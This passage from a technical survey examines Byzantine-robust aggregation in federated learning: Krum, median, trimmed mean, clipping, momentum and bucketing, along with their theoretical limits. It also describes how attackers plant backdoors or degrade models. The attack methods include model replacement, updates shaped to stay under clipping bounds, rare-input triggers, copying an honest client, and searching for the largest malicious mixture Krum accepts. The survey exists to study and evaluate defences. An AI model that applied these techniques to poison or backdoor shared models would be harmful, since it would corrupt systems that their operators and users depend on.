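The median adds a third term, $1/s$, which matters when clients have little data. They proved that no method can improve on the first two terms for problems whose error surface is shaped like a bowl. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and 400 examples each, both terms equal 0.005. Quadrupling the number of clients halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so adding clients doesn't reduce the error from a fixed share of attackers. More data per client reduces both terms.

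These rates leave out the number of parameters and assume that extreme values are rare in honest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that without that assumption, the error of both coordinate-wise rules can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

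The early proofs used such different assumptions that it was hard to compare the rules. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common measure, the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. It compares a rule's error with the spread of the honest updates:

$$\|F - \bar{u}_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|u_i - \bar{u}_S\|^2$$

$F$ is the rule's output, $S$ is any group of $n-f$ updates that might be the honest ones, and $\bar{u}_S$ is their mean. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, for essentially the same reason that no rule could identify the 1.3.

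With 100 clients and ten attackers, this minimum is 0.125. Up to constant factors, Allouah and colleagues' bounds are 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum, and 1.3 for the median and the geometric median. As the number of attackers falls to zero, so does the trimmed mean's bound, while the other three stay near 1.

Allouah and colleagues also improved the weaker rules by having the server first replace each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. In the original example, each honest number becomes 1.0625 and the malicious 100 becomes about 25.8. The median is then 1.0625, which equals the mean of the honest numbers.

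Multi-Krum took longer to analyse, although practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum. Blanchard and colleagues had proved a result for a slower version that reruns Krum after each selection, but left open the version that calculates the scores only once. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that this version is robust. With 100 clients, ten attackers and $m = 90$, their formulas put its coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6, and Krum's between 1.2 and 6.6. This is a better guarantee for Multi-Krum, though the ranges overlap. Their scores use one more neighbour than the original Krum, so the theorem needs only $n > 2f$. (In the five-number example, this version of Krum would pick 1.1.)

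*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) had already bounded the error of the same Multi-Krum variant by the largest distance between any two honest updates, so Bareilles and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call it the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The 2022 result implies a coefficient of at most about 9.4 in the 100-client case, but for a fixed share of attackers, this bound gets worse as the number of clients grows. The newer bound doesn't, which makes it much more useful for large systems.

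### What the guarantees assume

The most important assumption is that honest clients have similar data. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both assume that all honest clients draw their examples from the same source. Allouah and colleagues drop this assumption, but their bound grows with the spread of the honest updates, so it is weak when clients differ a lot. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though most clients are honest.

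The server also needs an upper bound, $f$, on the number of attackers. Krum uses $f$ in its scores, and the trimmed mean has to remove at least $f$ values from each end. Malicious values survive if the server sets $f$ too low, and it wastes honest data if it sets $f$ too high. The median doesn't need the exact number of attackers, only an honest majority.

This limit has to hold in each round, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose 10% of a large population of clients is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random each round. Krum can tolerate at most three attackers among ten clients, but about 1.3% of rounds will have four or more, which is about 13 rounds in a training run of 1,000. The theorem doesn't cover those rounds, though they don't necessarily do any damage.

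Apart from clipping, all these rules compare individual updates, which the server can't do under ordinary secure aggregation.

### Errors without an attacker, and the use of history

Some robust rules give the wrong answer even when every client is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that training with the median, the geometric median or Krum can miss the optimum on simple problems that ordinary averaging solves. Suppose each honest client sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median of any odd number of updates is +1 or −1.

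Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem in a digit-recognition test with 16 honest clients. Half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on down to the rarest. Each client computed its update from one image at a time, so most updates came from the two most common classes, and these three rules treated the rest as outliers. The models learned only those two classes and reached about 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean didn't have this limit. The researchers think median-like rules may be good enough for standard image tasks in which each update averages over many examples, but they warn against using them for unbalanced datasets and language tasks.

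They also proved a limit on any rule that uses only the current round's updates. An attacker can hide a small bias within the noise of honest updates, as the client that sent 1.3 did, and repeat it every round. The bias adds up, and the model keeps some error however long training continues.

Their remedy is to use each client's history. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each client sends a running average called momentum:

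$$m_i \leftarrow \beta\, m_i + (1-\beta)\, g_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this roughly averages the last ten gradients. An honest client that sends 0.9 in one round and 1.25 in another will average close to the other honest clients, while an attacker that always pushes towards 1.3 stays at 1.3. As the honest values draw together, the attacker becomes easier to distinguish from them.

The server then applies centred clipping, which limits each client's distance from the previous round's result $v$ rather than from zero:

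$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the clipping bound. If the previous result was 1.0 and $\tau = 0.3$, the original five numbers give 1.11, compared with 1.25 for ordinary clipping at 2.

The proof for centred clipping covers only cases where at most about 10% of clients are malicious. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the server must know in advance how noisy the honest gradients are. They proved that momentum also works with the median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious.

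Momentum requires clients to take part often, and the proof requires the malicious clients to be the same ones throughout. Both conditions are realistic for a group of hospitals, but a phone that takes part once in 10,000 rounds has no recent updates to average.

### Why convergence does not rule out a backdoor

The convergence theorems cover only a model's error on honest clients' data. If no honest client has a picture of a green car, that error is the same whether the model labels green cars as cars or as birds, so an attacker can add this backdoor without violating the theorems' guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues set backdoors aside as "orthogonal" to the attacks they study.

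Bhagoji and colleagues showed this in practice by switching the server in their ten-client system to Krum. The attacker trained its update to produce a false label while still performing well on ordinary examples. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the shared model converged to good accuracy but still gave the false label. The attacker only had to double its malicious change, instead of multiplying it by ten to offset averaging, because the server discarded all nine honest updates whenever Krum chose the attacker's.

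## Do these defences stop backdoors in practice?

Since the convergence theorems don't cover backdoors, only experiments can show whether robust aggregation stops them. Experiments since 2018 have had mixed results. The defences usually failed when the attacker had many clients or a rare trigger, but defences that take little compute were enough in experiments that assumed few attackers and common inputs.

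### Krum, the median and clipping against model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. Krum made the attack easier. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to supply the update that Krum picked.

Krum can choose an attacker's update over honest ones if the attacker's is smaller. Near convergence, each honest update mostly reflects one person's quirks, so honest updates point in unrelated directions. Suppose they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which is roughly true of random directions in a space with millions of dimensions. The squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2. If one attacker sends an update of length 0.5, also at right angles to the rest, its squared distance to each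 honest update is only 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. When the server assumes ten attackers among 1,000 clients, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 988 nearest neighbours. The attacker scores 1,235 and every honest client about 1,975, so Krum selects the attacker's update because it has the lowest score.

Because Krum applies the update it selects unchanged, the attacker only has to fit its backdoor into a short update. Krum's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it no longer applies near convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that Multi-Krum is similarly vulnerable, although an attacker facing Multi-Krum still has to scale up its update.

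Median-based aggregation resists model replacement, but it reduced accuracy even with no attacker present. A word-prediction model trained with it predicted 16.2% of words correctly, compared with 19.3% for averaging, a loss of about one correct prediction in six. One likely cause is that clients in this system update only the embeddings of words they have used. If fewer than half the clients in a round have used a word, the median change to its embedding is zero, and the model learns nothing about that word.

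The third defence was clipping followed by random noise, as in differentially private training. The server sends the clipping bound to every client, so the attacker knew it and scaled its updates to fit. With 1,000 clients in the round, the backdoor still worked when at least 50 (5%) were malicious. It worked much better for some trigger sentences than for others. When the researchers varied the noise at a fixed bound of 15, they left out five of their ten trigger sentences because those backdoors needed updates larger than the bound. Tighter bounds and stronger noise defeated the attack but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary words.

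An attacker would find it hard to make up 5% of a typical round in a large deployment. If the server selects phones at random from ten million, the attacker would need to control about 500,000 of them.

### Clipping on real people's handwriting

Sun and colleagues thought the early tests were too easy for the attacker. In their own test, they used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, about 100 images each, and treated each person as a client. The server drew 30 clients per round. The attacker picked some of the writers, usually 30, and tried to make the model read their 7s as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the same writers.

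Without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of malicious clients. The researchers compared 3.3%, which put one attacker in every round, with 0.33%, which put one in every tenth round. The attack weakened as the share fell below 1%. It also weakened when the attacker targeted more writers, because the model had to misclassify more styles of 7 and the honest clients had more correct examples to counteract the false ones.

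They then tested clipping with an attacker in every round. The attacker knew the bound and trained its update to stay within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. That bound stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it alone, but did when they also added a small amount of noise to each parameter, again with little loss of accuracy.

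This is good evidence that clipping can work when honest clients have relevant data. But Sun and colleagues wrote that their attack might not be the best possible within the bound, and that an attacker who could plan over several rounds might do better. They also gave no method for choosing the bound, and a developer who can't see individual updates may not know that 90% of them are shorter than 2.

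### Backdoors on rare inputs

Sun and colleagues asked in the title of their paper whether anyone can really backdoor federated learning. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues answered that attackers can if they choose inputs that honest clients almost never have.

They call these edge-case inputs. Formally, each one has a probability of at most some small number $p$ under the distribution that the data come from. The inputs are natural and unaltered, and a normal model would usually classify them correctly, but they are too uncommon to turn up in the training or test set. The researchers built five attacks of this kind:

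| Task | Rare input | What the attacker teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Next-word prediction | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering last word |

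The simplest attacker only poisoned its data and ran the normal training software. A stronger attacker also controlled the training and used projected gradient descent. It trained for a few steps, checked how far its model had moved from the shared one, and shrank the change if it exceeded a chosen limit, which kept the update small enough to look ordinary. A third attacker combined this with model replacement, keeping the original change small enough to pass even after being scaled up.

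Wang and colleagues tested these attackers on the planes, the digits and the tweets, with one attacker taking part in every tenth round. The server used clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum or the geometric median, or added noise to the shared model. The attackers who controlled their own training got past every aggregation rule. Krum even helped them, for the same reason as in the earlier tests. Wang and colleagues report that, across their experiments, the attacks needed 0.5 to 1% of clients to be malicious.

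The attacker who only poisoned data had less success. Clipping and the geometric median slowed the attack but didn't stop it. Krum and Multi-Krum mostly blocked it because training on poisoned examples produced long updates, although it got past Multi-Krum on the tweets. A developer who can prevent tampering with the training software therefore has an advantage, even if people can still feed it false data.

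The stronger attacks needed careful tuning. A limit that worked against clipping was too loose for Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, so for the planes the researchers set a tighter one and kept tightening it during training. They also started from models that were already 78% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 88% accurate on the digits, so the attacker avoided the early rounds, when backdoors fade fastest. They did not claim to have beaten every possible defence.

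They also tested how much the attack depended on its examples being rare, by giving some of those examples to honest clients with correct labels. The attack became weaker on all five tasks as the honest clients' share rose from none to half to 90%, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' results. At half, though, the attack was still fairly strong, so a few honest owners of Southwest photographs would not be enough to prevent it.

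Wang and colleagues also found that the backdoor was easier to plant in a wider version of their image network and harder to plant in a thinner one. Using a thinner network is a poor defence, however, because the network also does worse at its main task. The developer cannot count on finding the backdoor after training either, since Wang and colleagues proved that checking a network for one can be computationally intractable.

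### The honest clients that Krum rejected

When Krum did keep a backdoor out, it also kept out honest clients. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker, who labelled the planes as trucks, and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Throughout training, Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted an update from one of the honest clients, but only in rounds where several of them took part.

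A second experiment measured what the model lost when a defence was used. It had 90 clients with similar data, all of whom took part in every round. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. For 50 rounds, an attacker tried to teach the model that Southwest planes were trucks. Krum rejected the attacker, but it also rejected the client with the WOW photographs, and the finished model was bad at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned from that client but also learned the backdoor.

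Similarly, enough noise to weaken the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images. At higher noise levels, the model's accuracy in recognising Southwest planes as planes fell more than its overall accuracy.

These experiments show that attack success rate and average accuracy are not enough to judge a defence. Krum appears to have done well against the data-poisoning attacker on both measures, but it makes the model less accurate for people whose data differ from everyone else's, and there may be too few of them to affect the average.

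### Untargeted attacks and 250 million phones

Other researchers were meanwhile attacking the robust rules on their home ground, which is keeping up a model's general accuracy. Baruch and colleagues published an attack called *A Little Is Enough* in 2019. As Shejwalkar and colleagues summarise it, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each parameter, and all send

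$$\mu + z\sigma$$

with $z$ small enough for the result to pass as honest. The client that sent 1.3 in the earlier five-client example was doing much the same. Fang and colleagues (2020) tailored their attack to the server's rule. Their attackers push against the direction of honest training and search for a step that the rule will still accept. Both attacks did serious damage to models trained with rules that had convergence proofs.

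Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that this work assumed too many attackers. Typical studies of untargeted poisoning simulated 50 to 100 clients, all participating in every round, and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones.

They propose much lower limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. For Gboard, that is still a million phones and 100,000 phones respectively. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. They point out that anyone who already controlled that many phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins. These limits come from surveys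 and discussions among experts, including a workshop at Google, rather than a count of compromised phones, but they are far more plausible than 25%.

The researchers then designed stronger untargeted attacks and tested them on three datasets, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients in total and 25 to 50 taking part in each round. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1% at realistic shares of malicious clients. In most settings this remained true when 1% of clients were malicious. The researchers also ran one test for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated updates. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% with clipping.

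Clipping therefore did about as well as rules that need much more computation. Clipping only measures the length of each update, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. In a round with 5,000 clients, that is about 12.5 million comparisons, each covering every parameter in the model.

The paper's claim that even plain averaging is "highly robust" is less convincing. It gives two sets of figures for the handwriting data. In the introduction, realistic data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points and model poisoning by 10, but in the results the losses are about 5 and 2. More importantly, the paper scores each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. Its attack on averaging multiplies an update by an enormous number, which ruins the model as soon as the server selects a malicious client. A model ruined halfway through training would still be scored on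 its best accuracy before the attack. The developer could go back to a saved copy, but couldn't safely continue training from it.

The results for clipping depend less on that choice. They show that a company running a keyboard on a billion phones has little reason to fear that a few thousand compromised phones will noticeably lower the keyboard's accuracy.

Results on untargeted attacks don't settle whether these defences stop backdoors, because honest clients do more to correct untargeted attacks. To lower accuracy in general, an attacker has to make the model worse on inputs that nearly all honest clients have, and those clients correct the damage in every round. A backdoor on images of Southwest planes, for example, changes the model's answer on inputs that few or no honest clients have, so they do little to correct it. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix,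 where they write that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences but has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended system.

### Newer tests

By 2025, there were too many attacks and defences for a comparison of two or three to show much. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK*. They tested every pairing on two image datasets, with two training algorithms and with both similar and heterogeneous data across clients, for 2,040 settings in total. Seven of the attacks are designed to make the model give particular wrong answers, and most of those are backdoors.

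Fenaux and colleagues took the opposite approach and designed a separate attack for each defence. Their attacker knows the server's rule and all its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. They chose such a strong attacker because a defence that survives it should also survive any weaker one.

The table shows their results next to the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured for each rule on heterogeneous data without attackers. The columns come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable. FLAME, a more recent defence, groups updates by direction, clips the ones it accepts and adds noise.

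| Rule | Accuracy without attackers on CIFAR-10, from Shejwalkar and colleagues | Average attack success rate on digits, from Zhang and colleagues | Fewest attackers among 20 clients that broke it on CIFAR-10, from Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.6% | 76.7% | 1 |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | 75.6% | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 69.2% | – |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | 62.5% | – |
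| Median | 84.2% | 42.4% | – |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 32.5% | – |
| Krum | 46.9% | 29.1% | 1 |
| FLAME | – | 22.2% | 2 |

In the benchmark, clipping was hardly better than no defence. The test conditions may explain why this result differs from that of Sun and colleagues. Every client took part in every round, so the attackers never had to wait for the server to select them. Several attacks also used artificial triggers, such as a pattern of pixels added to the picture, and honest clients have no correctly labelled examples of those.

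Krum and Multi-Krum did much better than they had in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, but much of that advantage disappeared with heterogeneous data. Under federated averaging, the attack success rate with Krum was 20% when all clients had a similar mix of digits and 46% when their mixes differed. It rose from 19% to 55% with Multi-Krum, and from 6% to 40% with FLAME. Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence exists for heterogeneous data, which is normal in federated learning.

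Surprisingly, a simple attack also beat two more elaborate ones in the benchmark. Averaged over all the defences, a plain pixel pattern succeeded 73% of the time on the digits, compared with 60% for Wang and colleagues' rare-input attack and 52% for Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in rarely changed weights. Zhang and colleagues think the more elaborate attacks do worse because they have many settings that need adjusting to each dataset and training method. If so, the averages describe attackers who haven't adapted to the defence they face, and a determined attacker would do better.

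Fenaux and colleagues' attack on Krum shows what adapting can mean. The attacker starts with the malicious update $u_m$ that it would ideally like to send and the mean $u_b$ of the honest updates, and sends a mixture of the two:

$$u = \alpha\,u_m + (1-\alpha)\,u_b$$

The update ranges from ordinary at $\alpha = 0$ to fully malicious at $\alpha = 1$. The attacker runs Krum on its own computer to check whether it would select a given mixture, and searches for the largest $\alpha$ that passes by repeatedly halving the range, in at most ten steps. One attacker among 20 clients reached an attack success rate of 97% this way.

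A single attacker got past clipping by making every update exactly as long as the bound allowed, and reached a 90% success rate. Fenaux and colleagues found no bound that stopped this attack and still left a useful model. It took two attackers to break FLAME, with a success rate of 56%, and eight to reach 98%. Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%, was the most resistant defence and failed only when there were four attackers.

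The researchers propose pairing a rule such as Krum or FLAME with a short round of extra training on clean data after each aggregation. An attacker then has to send an update small enough to get past the rule but large enough for the backdoor to survive the extra training. The researchers conjecture that, with the right pair of defences, no update can do both. Three versions of the combination stopped every attack they tried, including those by the attacker with full information.

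This is the most encouraging result for the defence so far, but the approach has two drawbacks. Krum and FLAME are incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation, and the server needs clean examples that resemble the clients' private data. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set, and suggest that a developer could use public data or ask some users to volunteer theirs. A hospital network could probably get suitable examples this way, but a keyboard developer would find it harder because public text reads so little like private messages. It is also unclear whether a small clean set would remove a backdoor whose trigger is so rare that nothing in the set resembles it.

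### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to how far an attacker can move the model before honest clients move it back. Suppose the server clips updates to length $M$, weights clients equally and uses a server learning rate of 1. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all contributions is malicious, then after $T$ rounds the attackers can have moved the model by at most about

$$\varepsilon M T$$

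Sun and colleagues' attacker could push the model by 0.1 per round at a bound of 3, but still failed. Wang and colleagues' attacker succeeded on the same collection of handwriting with a bound of 2, even though it took part in only one round out of ten and its average push per round was roughly a tenth as strong. This is not a controlled comparison, because the networks and starting points differed, but the most obvious explanation is the choice of trigger. Sun and colleagues' honest clients had correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, while no honest client in Wang and colleagues' test had 7s from Swedish church records.

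The share of attackers then determines how long the attack takes. In Wang and colleagues' test with planes, about 1% of contributions were malicious and the bound was 2, so the attacker could move the model a distance of 1 in about 50 rounds. At the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, the same distance would take about 5,000 rounds. That gives honest clients plenty of time to undo the change, unless none of them has relevant data. Wang and colleagues found that attackers who took part very rarely could still plant a backdoor if training went on long enough. But none of these studies tested a rare trigger against clipping at a share of 0.01% over thousands of rounds, the case that matters most for a large phone deployment.

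In a group of 20 hospitals, by contrast, one compromised member is already 5% of the clients and takes part in every round, so Fenaux and colleagues' results apply. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely, because hospitals and banks sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. That is a reason to expect few attacks, but it doesn't help the aggregation rule withstand one.

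The remaining difference is what the attacker knows. The benchmark's attackers mostly used fixed settings, while Fenaux and colleagues' attacker could see everything. A real attacker probably falls in between. It can read the clipping bound if the server sends that bound to the phone, and it can practise the attack on its own data. Secure aggregation would hide the honest updates that Fenaux and colleagues' attack on Krum needs, but it would also prevent the server from running Krum.

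## Why is a malicious contribution hard to tell from an unusual one?

Krum and similar rules tend to reject honest clients with rare data along with the attackers. A better rule can make this mistake less often, but no rule can avoid it entirely, because the server sometimes receives exactly the same updates whether the unusual clients are honest or malicious.

Suppose 100 clients each report one number, and the server is meant to average the honest clients' numbers. Ten clients are malicious, but the server cannot identify them. Ninety clients report 0 and ten report 1.

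Suppose ten of 100 clients are attackers, and the server receives 0 from ninety clients and 1 from the other ten. If the attackers are the ten that reported 1, every honest client reported 0 and the honest mean is 0. If the attackers are among those that reported 0, the honest clients sent eighty 0s and ten 1s, so the honest mean is 10/90, or about 0.11. The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, so it must give the same estimate. The halfway point is off by about 0.056 in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

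In the second case, the attackers' contributions look normal because they agree with the majority. The attackers do harm by making ten honest clients look like outliers.

With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients and a distance $d$ between the two reported values, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is

$$\frac{f}{2(n-f)}\,d$$

With one attacker among 100 clients, this error is 0.005. It rises to 0.17 with 25 attackers and 0.33 with 40. If the unusual clients report 5 instead of 1, each error is five times as large. If all honest clients agree and outnumber the attackers, the server can take the most common value and make no error.

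The robustness coefficient of Allouah and colleagues requires a rule to return the honest clients' value exactly whenever they all agree. The rule must therefore return 0 here, because the ten 1s could be malicious. If the 1s are honest, the rule is off by 0.11. Dividing the square of that error (1/81) by the variance of the honest reports (8/81) gives 0.125, the minimum given earlier for 100 clients and ten attackers.

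### Limits that more training cannot remove

Real training has many rounds, so the server might hope to learn who is honest over time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that this doesn't always help. Let $S$ be the set of honest clients, $g_i$ the gradient of client $i$ and $\bar g$ the mean honest gradient. They assume a limit $G^2$ on honest disagreement that holds wherever the model is in training:

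$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2\le G^2$$

For any training method, there are then cases in which the honest clients' average error ends up above its minimum by an amount of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of that average error. The proof uses the same trick as the 100 clients, except that each client reports an entire error function instead of a number. The server could ask for as many gradients as it liked and still not know which clients to believe.

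More data from each client doesn't make unusual contributions easier to tell from malicious ones. When all clients draw their examples from one source, their disagreement is sampling noise, and it shrinks as each client gets more data. But when clients write about different things, as a football fan and a tax lawyer might, their disagreement remains however many messages each one writes. Momentum has the same limitation. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts a newer training algorithm to tolerate malicious clients, finds that momentum reduces the error from noise within each client's gradients but not the error from differences between clients.

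The fixed limit $G^2$ is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest clients and a model that multiplies its input by a single weight $w$. One client has an example with input 1 and answer 0, so its gradient is $w$. The other has input 0 and answer 1, so its gradient is always 0. Their disagreement grows as $w$ moves away from zero, so no fixed $G^2$ is large enough for every $w$. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the limit grow with the average gradient, to $G^2 + B^2\|\bar g\|^2$, which covers this example with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

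They proved that no method can guarantee anything unless $f/n$ is below $1/(2+B^2)$. Below that point, the excess error in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f-B^2f}$$

For the 100 clients above, with $B=0$ and each client's error equal to half the squared distance from its number, this comes to 0.0015, exactly the error added by missing the honest mean by 0.0556. The table gives the second factor for two values of $B^2$.

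| Attackers among 100 clients | Factor when $B^2=0$ | Factor when $B^2=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6 |
| 25 | 0.50 | No guarantee possible |

Differences between clients' data matter little when attackers are rare, but they lower the number of attackers a system can tolerate. Allouah and colleagues saw this in a digit-recognition test in which each client held only one kind of digit. They tried Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, averaging neighbouring updates before applying each one. All four failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, although earlier theory put the limit at half.

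### Attackers who copy an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues turned the argument into an attack called mimic, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. The server receives only genuine updates, but one person's data count several times over. (A server could spot exact copies, though the attackers could easily vary them a little.)

With five attackers among 25 clients, all the aggregation rules tested stayed above 90% accuracy at recognizing digits if the clients had similar data. When each client held only some of the digits, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 79% with the geometric median. Plain averaging still reached 93%, because one over-represented client changes an average only slightly.

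One remedy, bucketing, shuffles the clients into small random groups, averages each group's updates and applies the robust aggregation rule to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, so the rule discards less of the honest data. Groups of two raised accuracy under the mimic attack to 53% with Krum, 79% with the median and 91% with the geometric median. But a single attacker contaminates its whole group's average, so larger groups leave the rule with a larger share of bad inputs.

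### Can poisoned data do what a manipulated update does?

Limits on what a server can do against arbitrary updates also apply, under certain conditions, to ordinary training, where contributors supply data and the developer computes the gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*.

In one form of personalised federated learning, each user has a local model and a shared model links the local ones. Training minimises each user's error plus a penalty for the distance between their local model and the shared one. An attacker may send false gradients for the shared model, or may follow the rules and only supply false data. One theorem covers false gradients that settle to a fixed value. If these can bring the shared model to a chosen target, some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the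 attacker wants.

Suppose each model is a single weight that multiplies its input, and the penalty is the squared distance between each local model and the shared one. Nine honest users have plenty of data, and their local models are all at 0. The tenth user is an attacker who wants the shared model to be 1. The shared model settles at the average of the ten local models, so the attacker needs a local model of 10 and can get it by submitting examples such as input 1 with answer 10 and input 2 with answer 20. With enough of these examples, training fits the attacker's local model to 10, and the shared model moves to 1. The arithmetic is the same as in model replacement, but the attacker doesn't alter any update directly.

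The proof assumes that each user's error is convex, or bowl-shaped, and that the server's learning rate is constant. It also assumes local PAC* learning, which means that a user who supplies enough data always gets the local model those data describe, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that linear and logistic regression have this property.

Attacks that do equal harm can take different amounts of effort, however. In linear regression, one poisoned example is enough, but its input has to grow with the number of users and its answer with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check would catch it. The attacker can use ordinary-looking inputs instead, but then needs many more examples. In a digit-recognition test, 2,000 artificial images were effective against 60,000 honest examples. These images, generated from random pixels to lie close to the model's decision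 boundaries, would not pass for handwriting.

A language model does not meet several of the conditions. Its error is not convex. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the behaviour, so a user's data does not determine a unique model. Developers also usually pool contributors' text instead of fitting a local model to each one. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest one exception, training only the last layer of a network and keeping the others fixed. Even then, the attacker must find inputs that produce the internal representation the attack requires, and may not be able to do so using only real words.

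The simplest limits hold without this theorem. In Karimireddy and colleagues' proof, the attackers behave exactly as honest clients with different data would, so anyone who can supply data can carry out the same attack. The theorem matters for stronger attacks, where it isn't obvious that any dataset could produce the manipulated gradients.

Manipulated updates can still harm a model's performance on new examples more than poisoned data can. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) measured how much the final model can change when one honest example changes, since a model that is very sensitive to single examples may do badly on unseen ones. For convex problems and a near-optimal aggregation rule, with $f$ malicious clients among $n$, poisoned data add instability in proportion to $f/(n-f)$, while arbitrary updates can add $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$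 when at least a third of clients are malicious. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, that is 0.67 against 1.41, leaving out constants. An attacker who controls its updates can adapt them during training, but poisoned data are fixed in advance. Boudou and colleagues did not prove that the gap exists when less than a third of clients are malicious, which is the more realistic case.

### The case against large models

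*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) applies these limits to language models and recommendation systems. It concludes that such models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, and calls for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

They argue that a developer who wants ever more text ends up using what unknown people wrote. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about $10^{15}$ words in a decade, roughly 270,000 times as many. Some of these people would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams, and more text from each of them would not settle the disagreement.

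The next step is that training repeatedly averages gradients, so a training method that is secure for every learning problem must also be secure for computing an average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues then use the argument of the 100 clients in its general form. If honest vectors can have any length up to $\Delta$, no method can guarantee an error smaller than about

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta$$

They expect $\Delta$ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, they calculate that no method can guarantee a squared error below $10^6$.

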